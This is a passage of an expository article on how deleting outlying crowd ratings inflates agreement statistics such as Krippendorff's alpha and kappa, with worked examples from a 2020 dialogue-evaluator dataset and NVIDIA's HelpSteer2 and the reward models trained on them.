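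The 1-3-4-4 group contains the ratings for the Canada reply from the beginning, and either cut-off deletes the 1. Deleting it looks reasonable from the numbers alone, but the worker who gave it may have been the only one who remembered where the sister lives.

In the 1-1-4-5 group, two workers thought the reply terrible and two thought it good. The rule deletes the 5, even though another worker gave a 4, and turns an even split into a two-to-one majority for the lowest score.

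These examples are typical of the rule at this cut-off. A five-point scale allows 70 different combinations of four ratings, ignoring who gave which. The rule leaves only 16 intact: the five unanimous ones, the ten in which two workers give one score and two give another, and 1-2-4-5. It deletes one rating from another 40 and two from the remaining 14. Some combinations are much more common than others in practice, so these counts don't predict how many ratings a real dataset would lose.

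It hardly matters whether Zhao and colleagues used the constant. Without it, the rule deletes the lowest or highest rating whenever it differs from its neighbour. Leaving it out changes the outcome only for the combination 1-2-4-5, which would then lose the 1 and the 5.

The rule never deletes the two middle ratings, so no reply can lose more than two. Zhao and colleagues describe the 895 deletions as roughly one per reply, but that is an average. Since there are 900 replies, those that lost no ratings must outnumber those that lost two by exactly five. The paper doesn't give either number, but unless almost every reply lost exactly one rating, a fair number kept only two.

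### When three of the four agree

The 5 in the 4-4-4-5 group is deleted at both cut-offs because the group's MAD is zero, as it is whenever three of the four ratings are identical. The limit on distance from the median is the MAD multiplied by the constant and the cut-off, so it is zero at any cut-off, and the fourth rating is deleted even if it is only one point away.

In the earlier invented set of good replies, thirty are rated 5-5-5-4 and twenty are rated 4-4-4-5. The rule would delete all fifty dissenting ratings whatever the cut-off, even though each is only one point from the other three ratings of the same reply.

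Raising the cut-off to 2.5 does help with other groups, reducing the number of combinations that lose a rating from 54 to 32. But 20 of those 32 are three-against-one groups, and the rule is now inconsistent in a new way. A reply rated 1-3-3-5 has a MAD of 1 and keeps all its ratings, even though two of them are two points from the median. A reply rated 4-4-4-5 still loses the 5, which is only one point from the median.

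Correcting the factor of 1.4826 for small samples doesn't solve the problem either. That factor is accurate only for large samples. For samples of four, Akinshin estimates from simulated normal data that the right factor is 2.0172, so 1.4826 underestimates the standard deviation by about 27 percent on average. With the larger factor and a cut-off of 1.0, the groups rated 3-4-4-5 and 2-3-4-5 would keep all their ratings. The 4-4-4-5 group would still lose its 5, because its median absolute deviation is zero and remains zero when multiplied by any factor.

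The problem arises because ratings come in whole points. Times measured to the millisecond rarely tie exactly, so their MAD is almost never zero. Akinshin (2022), in *Quantile absolute deviation*, warns that using the MAD on discrete data, which can take only certain values, causes many problems in statistical inference. Oracle cautions that the method can be too aggressive with values that aren't really extreme. Four ratings on a five-point scale are discrete data and a very small sample, which is far from the conditions under which 1.4826 makes sense.

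If the MAD is zero, a program that compares distances with the limit, as in the four steps above, deletes the odd rating out. A program that divides each distance by the MAD may stop with an error, or it may treat the result as infinite and delete the rating anyway. A program could also skip groups with a MAD of zero. That would keep the 5 in 4-4-4-5, but it would also keep the 1 in 1-5-5-5, which is the clearest outlier that four ratings can contain.

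This choice could change the 895 deletions considerably, since groups in which three workers agree and one differs are probably common when workers rate the same reply. It matters far more than the constant. A better solution is to set a minimum for the MAD. With a minimum of half a point and a cut-off of 2.5, the limit is never below 1.85 points, so a rating one point from the median is always kept, while a lone 1 against three 5s is deleted. When three of the four workers agree, the limit is always 1.85 points.

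### Fixed distances and other rules

Some teams use a fixed distance for every item. *OpenVTON-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for software that generates images of people wearing clothes they haven't tried on. For its human evaluation, 76 participants rated images from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The researchers checked reliability on the tasks that at least three people had rated. For each quality, they deleted ratings more than one point from the task's median. They then subtracted each participant's average from that person's remaining ratings, to allow for strict and lenient raters, and computed alpha. They repeated this with a limit of 0.8 points:

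| Quality | Alpha, limit 1.0 | Ratings kept | Alpha, limit 0.8 | Ratings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.468 | 99.0% | 0.801 | 95.8% |
| Person | 0.680 | 95.6% | 0.866 | 81.5% |
| Texture | 0.518 | 94.4% | 0.697 | 73.9% |
| Shape | 0.748 | 96.1% | 0.922 | 85.0% |
| Realism | 0.835 | 95.9% | 0.923 | 90.2% |

Lowering the limit from 1.0 to 0.8 deletes ratings that are one point from the median. When an odd number of people rate a task, the median is a whole number, so a limit of 0.8 keeps only ratings identical to it. For background, deleting another 3.2 percent of the ratings raised alpha from 0.468 to 0.801, although the 95 percent interval for the higher figure runs from 0.338 to 0.891. The researchers chose the limit of 1.0 for their main results because it kept more data, and they advise readers to weigh the higher alphas against the loss of ratings.

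A fixed limit of one point is easier to defend than the MAD rule on groups such as 4-4-4-5 and 3-4-4-5, where it keeps every rating. But in a complete split such as 1-1-5-5, all four ratings are two points from the median, so the limit deletes them all and the reply disappears from the data. At least the team doesn't end up with a label of 3 that no worker chose.

In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020), five annotators answered each of 4,712 questions about conversations with chatbots and people. For each question, the researchers deleted the label furthest from the mean if its distance exceeded half the standard deviation of the five. This rule is less cautious than it seems, because the furthest of five values always lies at least 0.89 standard deviations from the mean unless all five are identical. The rule therefore deletes one label from every question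 on which the annotators differ at all. If four annotators answer 4 and one answers 5, it deletes the 5.

Outlier screening has a longer history in standardised tests of picture and sound quality, which use much larger panels than the usual three to five crowd workers. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes guidelines for these tests. *LMM4Edit* (2025) and *MIEScore* (2026) apply ITU screening to ratings of AI-edited images, and *ITIScore* (2026) applies it to ratings of model-written image captions. All three describe the same procedure. If an item's ratings are normally distributed, a rating is an outlier when it lies more than 2 standard deviations from the item's mean; otherwise, the limit is √20 (about 4.5) standard deviations. The researchers delete outliers and exclude any rater with more than 5 percent outlying ratings.

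This screening removed 2.26 percent of the ratings in *LMM4Edit*, 1.83 percent in *ITIScore* and 5.24 percent in *MIEScore*, compared with 25 percent in the dialogue dataset. No study excluded a rater. The *MIEScore* figures are inconsistent, because if no rater had more than 5 percent outliers, outliers can't make up 5.24 percent of all the ratings. Either *MIEScore* deleted some ratings for another reason or one of the figures is wrong.

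Even when the procedure deletes few ratings, some of them may not be mistakes, because about 4.6 percent of values in a normal distribution lie more than 2 standard deviations from the mean by chance. The procedure is also unsuitable for small groups. By the formula given earlier for the largest possible distance, the 2-standard-deviation limit can't delete anything from a group of fewer than six ratings, and the √20 limit can't delete anything from a group of fewer than 22. The ITU limits would have deleted none of the 3,600 ratings in the dialogue dataset.

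A team can also delete whole items on which raters disagree. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), a study of language models for online mental-health services, had nine assessors judge email subject lines. Alpha for all 2,277 ratings was below 0.667. The researchers calculated the proportion of assessors who agreed on each subject line, then raised the minimum proportion step by step while tracking alpha and the amount of data left. They chose a minimum of 57 percent, which raised alpha to 0.70 and left 137 of the 253 subject lines, with 1,233 ratings. Unlike the MAD rule, this method keeps all nine ratings of each remaining item, but it removes most of the subject lines that people found hard to judge.

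## Why deleting outliers raises alpha even when ratings are random

Alpha is higher when raters disagree less about the same item, relative to the disagreement in the whole dataset. An outlier rule applied to one item at a time deletes the ratings furthest from the others on that item. The resulting rise in alpha is circular, because the rule removes the disagreement that alpha measures, whether or not the deleted ratings were mistakes.

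The MAD rule deletes all fifty dissenting ratings from the invented set of good replies described earlier. The remaining ratings of each reply all agree, so alpha rises from 0.28 to 1, even though the workers are no better at telling the replies apart.

### Four workers who never read the replies

Suppose four workers rate each reply by picking a number from 1 to 5 at random. Each reply then gets one of 625 equally likely sequences of ratings. A dataset that contains each sequence once therefore has exactly the mix of ratings that such workers would produce in the long run. Its 2,500 ratings have an alpha of 0, because two ratings of the same reply differ as much, on average, as two ratings of different replies.

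The following calculation is new and does not come from a published study. It applies the MAD rule to all 625 groups with the constant 1.4826 and a cut-off of 1.0, as in the 2020 dialogue dataset. When the MAD is zero, any rating that differs from the median counts as an outlier. Three of the groups show the method:

| Ratings | Variance before | Ratings left | Variance after | Number left × variance |
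|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3-3-5 | 2.67 | 3-3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-1-4-5 | 4.25 | 1-1-4 | 3 | 9 |
| 1-1-5-5 | 5.33 | 1-1-5-5 | 5.33 | 21.3 |

The last column is there because alpha weights each reply's variance by its number of ratings. Over all 625 groups, the column sums to 1,464, compared with 5,000 before deletion. The other half of the calculation is the squared distance of every remaining rating from the overall mean of 3. These distances sum to 2,920, also down from 5,000. Interval alpha is therefore

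1 − 1,464 / 2,920 = 0.50

The rule has deleted 752 ratings, or 30 percent, and raised the alpha of random ratings to 0.50. Alpha rises because the average variance within replies falls from 2 to 0.84, while the variance of all the ratings falls only from 2 to 1.67. A reply that happened to get 1-1-1-4 now has three 1s, and one that got 5-5-5-2 has three 5s, so a chance difference looks like unanimous agreement that the first reply is terrible and the second excellent.

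Other versions of the rule have the same effect to different degrees:

| Rule applied to random ratings | Ratings deleted | Alpha afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 1.0 | 30% | 0.50 |
| Cut-off 1.0, without the constant 1.4826 | 32% | 0.55 |
| Cut-off 1.0, skipping groups with a MAD of zero | 27% | 0.39 |
| Cut-off 2.5 | 9% | 0.22 |
| Cut-off 2.5, MAD of at least half a point | 8% | 0.22 |
| Cut-off 3.0 | 7% | 0.19 |

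Setting a minimum for the MAD improves the choice of which ratings to delete, but it does not make the resulting alpha more trustworthy. How much alpha rises also depends on which scale points people use. If the random workers picked only 4s and 5s, equally often, a cut-off of 1.0 would delete just 12.5 percent of the ratings and raise alpha to 0.43.

Deleting 30 percent of these ratings at random would leave alpha at about 0, so having fewer ratings does not by itself raise alpha. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) uses random removal as a baseline when it compares methods for removing whole annotators.

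### Data that starts at 0.43

The workers in the dialogue dataset clearly distinguished better replies from worse ones to some extent. Their alpha was 0.431 before any deletion, whereas four random ratings for each of 900 replies would almost always give an alpha within 0.04 of zero. Because their ratings were not all random, the random example can't show how much of the rise from 0.431 to 0.815 was automatic.

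Two more invented datasets start closer to that point. In the first, a quarter of the replies deserve a 2, half a 3 and a quarter a 4. The workers are all equally good, and each is equally likely to give the deserved score, one point more or one point less. In the second, the deserved scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5. Three of the four workers always give the deserved score, and the fourth clicks at random. The table shows the results for a cut-off of 1.0. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance between a reply's label and the score it deserves.

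| | All workers equally good | One careless worker per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha before | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Ratings deleted | 22% | 20% |
| Alpha after | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Typical error of the label before | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Typical error of the label after | 0.63 | 0 |

The second dataset is the most favorable case for deletion. If most workers are careful and a minority are not, the outlying rating is probably the careless one, and removing it brings the label closer to the truth. This is a reasonable hope on a crowdsourcing platform, where some people click through tasks without reading.

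In the first dataset, alpha also rises a great deal, but the labels get worse. Suppose a reply deserves a 3 and its ratings are 4, 4, 4 and 2, with a mean of 3.5. The rule deletes the 2, which was as accurate as each of the 4s, and the label moves to 4. With only four ratings, the majority is often wrong by chance, and the deleted ratings would have pulled the mean back toward the correct score.

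A higher alpha after deletion therefore can't show that deletion improved the labels. Zhao and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.815, higher than the 0.74 in the first dataset. Theirs could be higher because some of their workers were careless, because their replies varied more in quality, or because their workers' errors were distributed differently, and we can't tell which from the remaining ratings.

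### The same problem in experiments

Psychologists have debated a similar problem. When they compare groups of participants, they can look for outliers within each group or across all the data. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, found that both practices were common in a leading journal, and that deleting outliers within groups can produce false-positive rates as high as 43 percent, when researchers normally aim for 5 percent. Deleting outliers this way reduces the spread inside each group, so random differences between the groups look too large to be due to chance.

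In a ratings dataset, each reply is a group of ratings. Interval alpha compares the spread within replies with the total spread, and the standard test for differences between several groups relies on the same comparison. Deleting ratings reply by reply therefore means deleting them within each group, which André warns against, and here each group has only four ratings.

André's remedy, looking for outliers across all the data, makes little sense for ratings. A 1 is an ordinary rating on a five-point scale and is suspicious only when the other workers gave the same reply a 5. *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a commentary on André's paper, argues that in experiments, deleting outliers within groups can be right if deleting them across groups would make selection bias worse, so the choice depends on how the bad data probably arose.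 This supports looking for careless clicks within each reply, but it doesn't make an alpha computed afterwards valid.

In *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, Karch (2024) rejects both methods. Karch simulated two groups with a real difference between them and deleted outliers across groups using several rules, including one based on the MAD. The estimated difference was usually biased, and in some conditions the 95 percent confidence intervals never contained the true value. With skewed data and a MAD cut-off of 3, deletion raised the chance of detecting the difference from 55 to 95 percent, even though it made the estimated difference 11 percent too small. The extra detections occurred because deletion led to understated uncertainty. Karch recommends keeping the data and using statistics that outliers barely affect.

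The obvious statistic of this sort for ratings is the median. Using the median of all four ratings as the label would give a typical error of 0.58 in the first invented dataset and 0 in the second. That is slightly better than deletion in one dataset and equally good in the other, though the plain mean is still best when all workers are equally good. Because the team keeps every rating, it can also report the original alpha.

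### Conditions for measuring reliability

Hayes and Krippendorff set conditions that data must meet before any coefficient can measure its reliability. The observers have to follow the same instructions and work independently of one another. The items should be a random sample of the material, or close to one, and the observers should be the kind of people other researchers could find elsewhere.

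Crowdworkers may well have met the first condition when they gave their ratings. Deleting outliers then violates it, because whether one worker's rating is kept depends on what the other three gave. For example, a rating of 2 is kept if the others gave 2, 2 and 3, but deleted if they gave 4, 4 and 4. Alpha can be calculated with missing ratings, but this doesn't correct the problem, because the formula treats all missing ratings the same, whatever the reason they are missing.

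Deleting whole items breaks the second condition too. *From "Help" to Helpful*, a study of email subject lines, used alpha itself to decide which subject lines to keep. The filter removed 57 percent of the "Fair" ratings, 42 percent of the "Good" ratings and 37 percent of the "Poor" ratings. It also affected the eleven language models unequally, keeping 17 of the 23 subject lines from one model but only 9 from each of two others. According to the paper, the filter preserved the models' relative ranking. But the final alpha of 0.70 excludes the 46 percent of subject lines that the filter removed, which a counselling service would also have to handle.

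This filter also raises alpha when ratings are random. If nine assessors sorted subject lines into the three categories at random and a team kept those on which at least six agreed, nominal alpha would rise from 0 to 0.23. Only 13 percent of the subject lines would pass the filter, compared with 54 percent in the study, so its assessors were not guessing.

Deleting single ratings has a similar but milder effect. Zhao and colleagues kept all 900 replies, but replies that lost ratings count for less in the final alpha.

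The third condition concerns reproducibility. Krippendorff writes that departures from proper conditions inflate agreement and lead to mistaken assurances that the data is replicable. Another team that gave the same instructions to four similar workers should expect an alpha near 0.431, and would reach 0.815 only if it also deleted ratings. A team could reasonably treat collection and deletion as a single procedure, but to measure how reproducible its labels are, it would have to run the whole procedure twice with different workers and compare the two sets of labels.

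### Researchers who have objected

Papers report agreement computed after filtering more often than they explicitly criticize it. Minish, Galster and Gilson (2026), in *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering*, object to the practice in earlier work on classifying students' reflective writing. In one study they discuss, Nehyba and Štefánik initially found kappas of 0.10 to 0.51 between pairs of annotators. They then kept only the sentences on which most annotators agreed, had their two most consistent annotators settle the remaining disagreements, and reported kappas of 0.35 to 0.67. Settling disagreements by consensus also raises kappa, so the filter can't account for the whole increase.

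Minish and colleagues argue that such figures leave out the most ambiguous cases, where the categories are hardest to apply consistently, and that filtering distorts how often each category seems to occur. Without filtering, their own alphas were above 0.8 for six of eight categories and 0.72 and 0.68 for the other two. The annotators had discussed disagreements between rounds, which Krippendorff also warns against, but a later check on texts they had annotated independently gave 0.80 and 0.76 for the two weakest categories.

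*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) contains a rare case of researchers correcting their own figure, in this case for agreement between an automatic classifier and human labels. At first, a reviewer re-examined only the human labels that disagreed with the classifier, and agreement was 0.950. This review could remove disagreements but never uncover a mistake shared by the classifier and the human label. Using a second annotator's labels alone gave 0.975. The researchers then fixed a rule in advance that sent every disagreement to review, whichever side the classifier was on, and agreement fell to 0.900. They published all three figures and described the first as "inflated by its selection rule".

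### Better checks

Papers should at least report alpha for all the ratings and for the filtered ones, along with the number deleted. Zhao and colleagues did this in an appendix, which makes it possible to discuss their case, but their main text gives only alpha after deletion. James also recommends reporting the spread of each item's labels. This is most useful before deletion, because deletion narrows the spread.

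A team should also choose its rule before it sees any ratings. It can do this by preregistration, which means depositing a dated plan, usually in a public registry, before collecting data. For the MAD rule, the plan would need to state the cut-off, the constant, what happens when the MAD is zero, and the difference function for alpha. It should also say that the team will apply the rule only once, because a second pass finds new outliers. The ratings 1-1-4-5 become 1-1-4 after one pass and 1-1 after another, so an even split becomes unanimous. Zhao and colleagues decided to delete outliers after finding that alpha was low, which left them free to choose a rule and a cut-off that would raise it enough. Preregistration would have removed that freedom but not the automatic rise in alpha, which also occurred in the random example, where the rule was fixed from the start.

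A team can measure the automatic rise by shuffling its own ratings. It pools them all, assigns four at random to each reply, applies the rule and computes alpha, then repeats this many times. The average is the alpha the rule would produce if workers used the scale just as they did but ignored the replies. Subtracting this average from the real alpha would not give a corrected alpha, however. Shuffling removes the real differences between replies, so the average is easy to exceed for data that started at 0.431. A stricter comparison is with simulated ratings that have the same starting alpha and only honest errors, like the first of the two invented datasets above.

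A higher alpha after deletion doesn't show whether the labels improved. One simple check is how much they changed. *VEATIC* (2023), which introduces a dataset of emotion ratings for videos, found one annotator whose ratings correlated only weakly with everyone else's. It computed the consensus with and without this person, found a correlation of 0.999 between the two versions, and kept the annotator to avoid losing a possible alternative view. There is hardly any reason to delete raters when the labels change this little. If the labels change a lot, the team needs outside evidence about which version is better.

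A team can get that evidence by having new annotators rate a random sample of the replies, then comparing the means of all the new ratings with both the original labels and the filtered ones. In the invented dataset where all workers were equally good, the correlation with a new panel of four would be 0.75 for the original labels and 0.65 for the filtered ones. In the dataset with one careless worker per reply, it would be 0.90 for the original labels and 0.95 for the filtered ones. Alpha rose in both datasets, but the correlation would rise only in the second. The check need not require many ratings. Four for each of 220 replies would come to 880, fewer than the 895 that Zhao and colleagues deleted.

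A team with no money left can set aside one randomly chosen rating of each reply before it looks for outliers. It then makes two labels from the other three ratings, one with deletion and one without, and checks which is closer to the rating it set aside. The comparison needs many replies because single ratings are noisy. The deletion rule may also behave differently with three ratings than with four. Neither test can detect a mistake that the original workers share with the people who check them.

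## What filtering does to the labels and the models trained on them

### From ratings to labels

If three workers give a reply a 5 and the fourth gives it a 1, the label is their mean, 4.0. The MAD rule deletes the 1, and the label rises to 5.0. A reply that all four workers gave a 5 has the same label, so a model trained on the filtered data can't learn that one of the two replies divided the workers. The table shows more groups of ratings at the cut-off of 1.0 that Zhao and colleagues used:

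| Ratings | Label before | Ratings left | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-5-5-5 | 5.0 | 5-5-5-5 | 5.0 |
| 1-5-5-5 | 4.0 | 5-5-5 | 5.0 |
| 4-4-4-4 | 4.0 | 4-4-4-4 | 4.0 |
| 3-4-4-5 | 4.0 | 4-4 | 4.0 |
| 1-1-4-5 | 2.75 | 1-1-4 | 2.0 |

With four ratings, the rule can move a label by at most one point. Whether this improves the label depends on why the worker gave the 1. If they clicked the wrong button, 5.0 is the better label. If they noticed something offensive that a quarter of users would also object to, a model trained on the new label learns to give such replies the highest score.

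Deletion can also remove information without changing the label. The reply rated 3-4-4-5 has a label of 4.0 before and after deletion, but its two remaining ratings are identical, so the reply now looks uncontroversial. Before deletion, a researcher could have used the spread of the ratings to choose which replies needed more ratings.

Filtering also tends to move labels apart. A dissenting rating usually pulls the mean toward the middle of the scale, and deleting it returns the mean to the majority's score. In the earlier invented set of good replies, deletion changes the labels from 5, 4.75 and 4.25 to 5, 5 and 4. The real difference between the first two disappears, and the difference between the last two doubles. For the purely random ratings in the previous section, the rule would raise the standard deviation of the labels from 0.71 to 1.02, even though the labels reflect no real differences.

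### The evaluator trained on the 2020 ratings

Zhao and colleagues' evaluator takes a conversation and a reply and outputs a score from 1 to 5. They built it from RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook researchers had trained on a large amount of text. They first trained it to distinguish the real next line of a conversation from a random one, which requires no ratings. They then trained it on the labels of 720 of their 900 replies, using 90 more to monitor training and the other 90 to test the result.

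On the 90 test replies, the evaluator's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with the labels and a rank correlation of 0.66. Two earlier evaluators, ADEM and RUBER, had Pearson correlations of 0.34 and 0.37. On the companion set of PersonaChat replies, the evaluator trained on DailyDialog reached 0.69.

They deleted outliers before splitting the data, so the test labels were filtered too. They did not report how well an evaluator trained on all 3,600 ratings performs, or how well their own evaluator predicts the unfiltered means. The comparison with ADEM and RUBER probably holds, because all the evaluators were tested on the same labels and the gap is large. But the paper provides no evidence that deleting outliers improved the evaluator.

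Filtering the test labels could have raised or lowered the 0.64 correlation. In the previous section's invented dataset where all workers are equally good, an evaluator that always predicted the deserved score would have a correlation of 0.87 with the original labels and 0.75 with the filtered ones. In the dataset where one worker per reply is careless, the correlations would be 0.95 and 1.00. A small effect would also have been hard to detect, since the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.64 on 90 items runs from about 0.50 to 0.75.

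The published figures are some evidence that deleting ratings increased the spread of the labels. The test labels had a standard deviation of 1.42. If they were means of four unfiltered ratings, and single ratings had a reliability of 0.431, the single ratings would need a variance of about 3.5. That is close to the maximum of 4 on a five-point scale, which requires half the ratings to be 1s and the other half 5s. Unfiltered labels therefore probably varied less, although 90 items is a small sample.

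In an experiment resembling a test of noisy labels, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the human scores. When the noise had a standard deviation of half a point, the Pearson correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. They concluded that the evaluator was fairly robust, but they don't specify whether they added the noise before training or only when testing. Adding it only to the test labels would lower the correlation to about 0.60 regardless of what the evaluator had learned. The noise was also unrelated to the ratings, whereas deleting ratings always moves a label in a direction that depends on them.

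In another of their experiments, an evaluator trained on only about 100 labels performed nearly as well as one trained on all 720. Instead of relying on deletion, they could therefore have spent the same money on 450 replies with eight ratings each. By the Spearman–Brown formula, labels based on eight ratings would have had a reliability of 0.86 without any deletions, compared with 0.75 for four.

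### Later uses of the evaluator and its data

*Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation* (2020), a paper by other researchers, used the evaluator to approximate human judgment of generated replies and cited the correlations of 0.64 and 0.66 in support. It also reported ratings from paid human raters, so the evaluator was not its only evidence.

The 2021 competition organized by Zhang and colleagues included both filtered datasets among its 14 development benchmarks. Participants could use these benchmarks to tune their evaluators but could not train them on human quality scores. *MME-CRS* (2022), which describes the winning method, lists the two datasets among those used for validation.

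Development labels can influence which evaluators researchers build even if nobody trains on them directly. An evaluator can match a benchmark's labels well and still be of little use elsewhere. One team had by far the highest average correlation on the 14 development datasets, 0.52, and the lowest on the hidden test data, 0.02. Nobody showed that filtered labels contributed to this drop, and the organizers expected every team to do worse on the hidden data because its distribution differed from the development data's.

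Some researchers have replaced human ratings entirely when agreement was poor. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) replaced the human ratings in most of its datasets of whole dialogues with ratings from GPT-4, partly for this reason. The new labels are consistent, but they can't show where people disagreed.

### HelpSteer2

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 is a much larger example of filtering. NVIDIA's contractor, Scale AI, recruited about 1,000 annotators in the United States. For each prompt, an annotator scored two responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Three annotators rated each response, or five if the first three disagreed widely, with an average of 3.41 annotators per response. Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest ratings for each response.

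The contractor also had at least two people review each annotation and removed annotations from people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the NVIDIA team dropped the roughly 10 percent of samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. In total, filtering removed about half of all annotations, leaving 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts.

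Suppose the first three annotators rate a response 0, 3 and 4 for helpfulness, and the two extra annotators rate it 1 and 4. The mean of all five ratings is 2.4. The three ratings closest to each other are 3, 4 and 4, with a mean of 3.67. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that the published labels are rounded means, so this response gets a 4, the highest score. The final filter keeps the response because the remaining ratings differ by at most one point, even though two of the five annotators thought it was poor.

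Wang and colleagues measured agreement at three stages with quadratic weighted kappa:

| Quality | First ratings | After improvements | After the final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

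The first rise in kappa has several causes. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines during the project, for example on whether a coherent response has to fit the earlier conversation, which may have made the ratings more consistent. But at the same stage they also kept the three closest ratings and removed annotators, which would raise kappa even if nobody rated any better.

The second rise comes from deletion alone. The final filter used only the helpfulness ratings, and kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, which is nearly the same as helpfulness in this data. It rose by about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which have little to do with helpfulness. A careless annotator would probably rate all five qualities badly, so if the filter had mainly removed careless work, agreement on complexity and verbosity should have improved more. This suggests the filter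 mainly removed responses whose helpfulness was in dispute.

Coherence also has a low kappa because nearly all the responses were coherent. Its average score was 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation for annotators to agree on, as in the invented set of good replies.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the reliability of a single helpfulness rating in HelpSteer2 at 0.48 using all the raters, 0.62 comparing one annotator with the others, and 0.78 using only the three raters kept. The 0.48 estimate is close to the kappa of the first ratings, 0.465, which suggests that choosing among ratings explains much of the rise in kappa to 0.791. If the 0.62 estimate is used instead, better guidelines could explain more of the rise. Because these estimates and kappa are different statistics, comparing them can't show exactly how much each factor contributed.

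A companion dataset makes the causes easier to separate, because the guidelines and the annotators' answers stayed the same while the filtering changed. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators which of two responses was better, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Kappa was 0.489 for the raw answers. It rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three closest answers per pair and dropped the 10 percent of pairs with the widest remaining spread, and to 0.878 when they also excluded pairs with an average near zero.

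### Do models learn better from filtered ratings?

The largest reward model NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2, with 340 billion parameters, scored 92.0 percent on RewardBench in June 2024, higher than any other model then listed. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and tests whether a reward model gives the better one the higher score.

Wang and colleagues also trained the same smaller base model, Llama 3 70B, on both HelpSteer datasets. It scored 88.8 percent with HelpSteer2 and 66.1 percent with the original. We can't attribute all of the 22.7-point difference to filtering, because the datasets differed in many other ways. The original had one annotator per response, so averaging could not reduce random errors in its labels. Its responses all came from one language model and were on average a third as long as HelpSteer2's, which came from several models and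 people. Its prompts were business tasks based on long documents, while most of HelpSteer2's were real requests to ChatGPT.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* contains a direct test. The researchers trained the same kind of reward model on differently filtered versions of their data and compared the RewardBench scores:

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
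| Three closest answers, disputed pairs dropped | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Three closest answers, disputed pairs included | 92.7 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| All answers, disputed pairs included | 92.3 | 98.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 |

This is evidence for filtering, since the model did better with less data. The largest overall loss was in Chat-Hard, which pairs a good response with a great one. But the total difference is 1.4 points, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report. Removing 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark changed the score by 0.4 points, as much as restoring the outlying answers did.

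RewardBench also treats one response in every pair as correct. Recognizing that people would disagree about a pair doesn't improve a model's score, so the benchmark can't measure the loss of the information about disagreement that filtering removed.

Experiments with other kinds of filter have had mixed results. *WorldPM* (2025) used existing reward models to filter preference data from two question-and-answer sites. Filtering the Quora data raised the resulting model's RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4, but filtering the StackExchange data raised it only from 84.4 to 84.9. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) compared subsets chosen by a reward model with random subsets of the same size, and again the benefit depended on the dataset. Filtering probably helps most when the original data is poor.

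*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) used several language models to judge whether texts were factually consistent with their sources, then had experts review cases where the models contradicted the existing labels. Between 6 and 21 percent of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95 percent confident, the experts agreed with the models rather than the labels over two thirds of the time. Removing or reversing the flagged labels in training data improved the trained models by up to 4 percent.

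None of these three studies deleted ratings for being far from other people's. A reward model or an ensemble of language models can, in principle, favor a lone dissenter's rating when the majority is wrong, which the MAD rule never does. Labels for factual consistency are also better suited to correction than labels for appropriateness, because they more often have a right answer.

### What the deleted disagreements were about

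NVIDIA later allowed researchers to publish the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those it had filtered out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them in *Diverging Preferences* to study why annotators disagreed. For each pair of responses, they assumed an annotator preferred the one that annotator had rated more helpful. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight or tied. Diverging pairs made up 24 percent of HelpSteer2 and 39 percent of MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair.

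Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely reasons, often more than one per pair. For HelpSteer2, the main ones were:

| Likely reason for the disagreement | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 44% |
| Formatting | 32% |
| Errors in a response | 24% |
| Unclear prompt | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% |

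In one MultiPref example, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists considerations in 356 words and the other answers in 53. Annotators can read both carefully and still prefer different ones. The 24 percent of disagreements attributed to errors refers to errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed and others thought unimportant, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the disagreements were annotators' mistakes.

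These percentages are rough because they come from only 50 pairs and the researchers inferred the reasons without asking the annotators. The researchers' alpha when labeling the reasons was 0.62 on HelpSteer2, which is too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. Still, the error would have to be very large for carelessness to be the main reason instead of style and unclear requests.

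A reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses in a pair an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and 0.86 points apart when most considered them tied. The average gap was 1.22 points for diverging pairs, and 1.34 for pairs where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. The paper describes the gaps for diverging pairs as similar to those for agreed preferences. That is fair for the strongly diverging pairs, but the average gap for diverging pairs is about halfway between the averages for agreement and ties.

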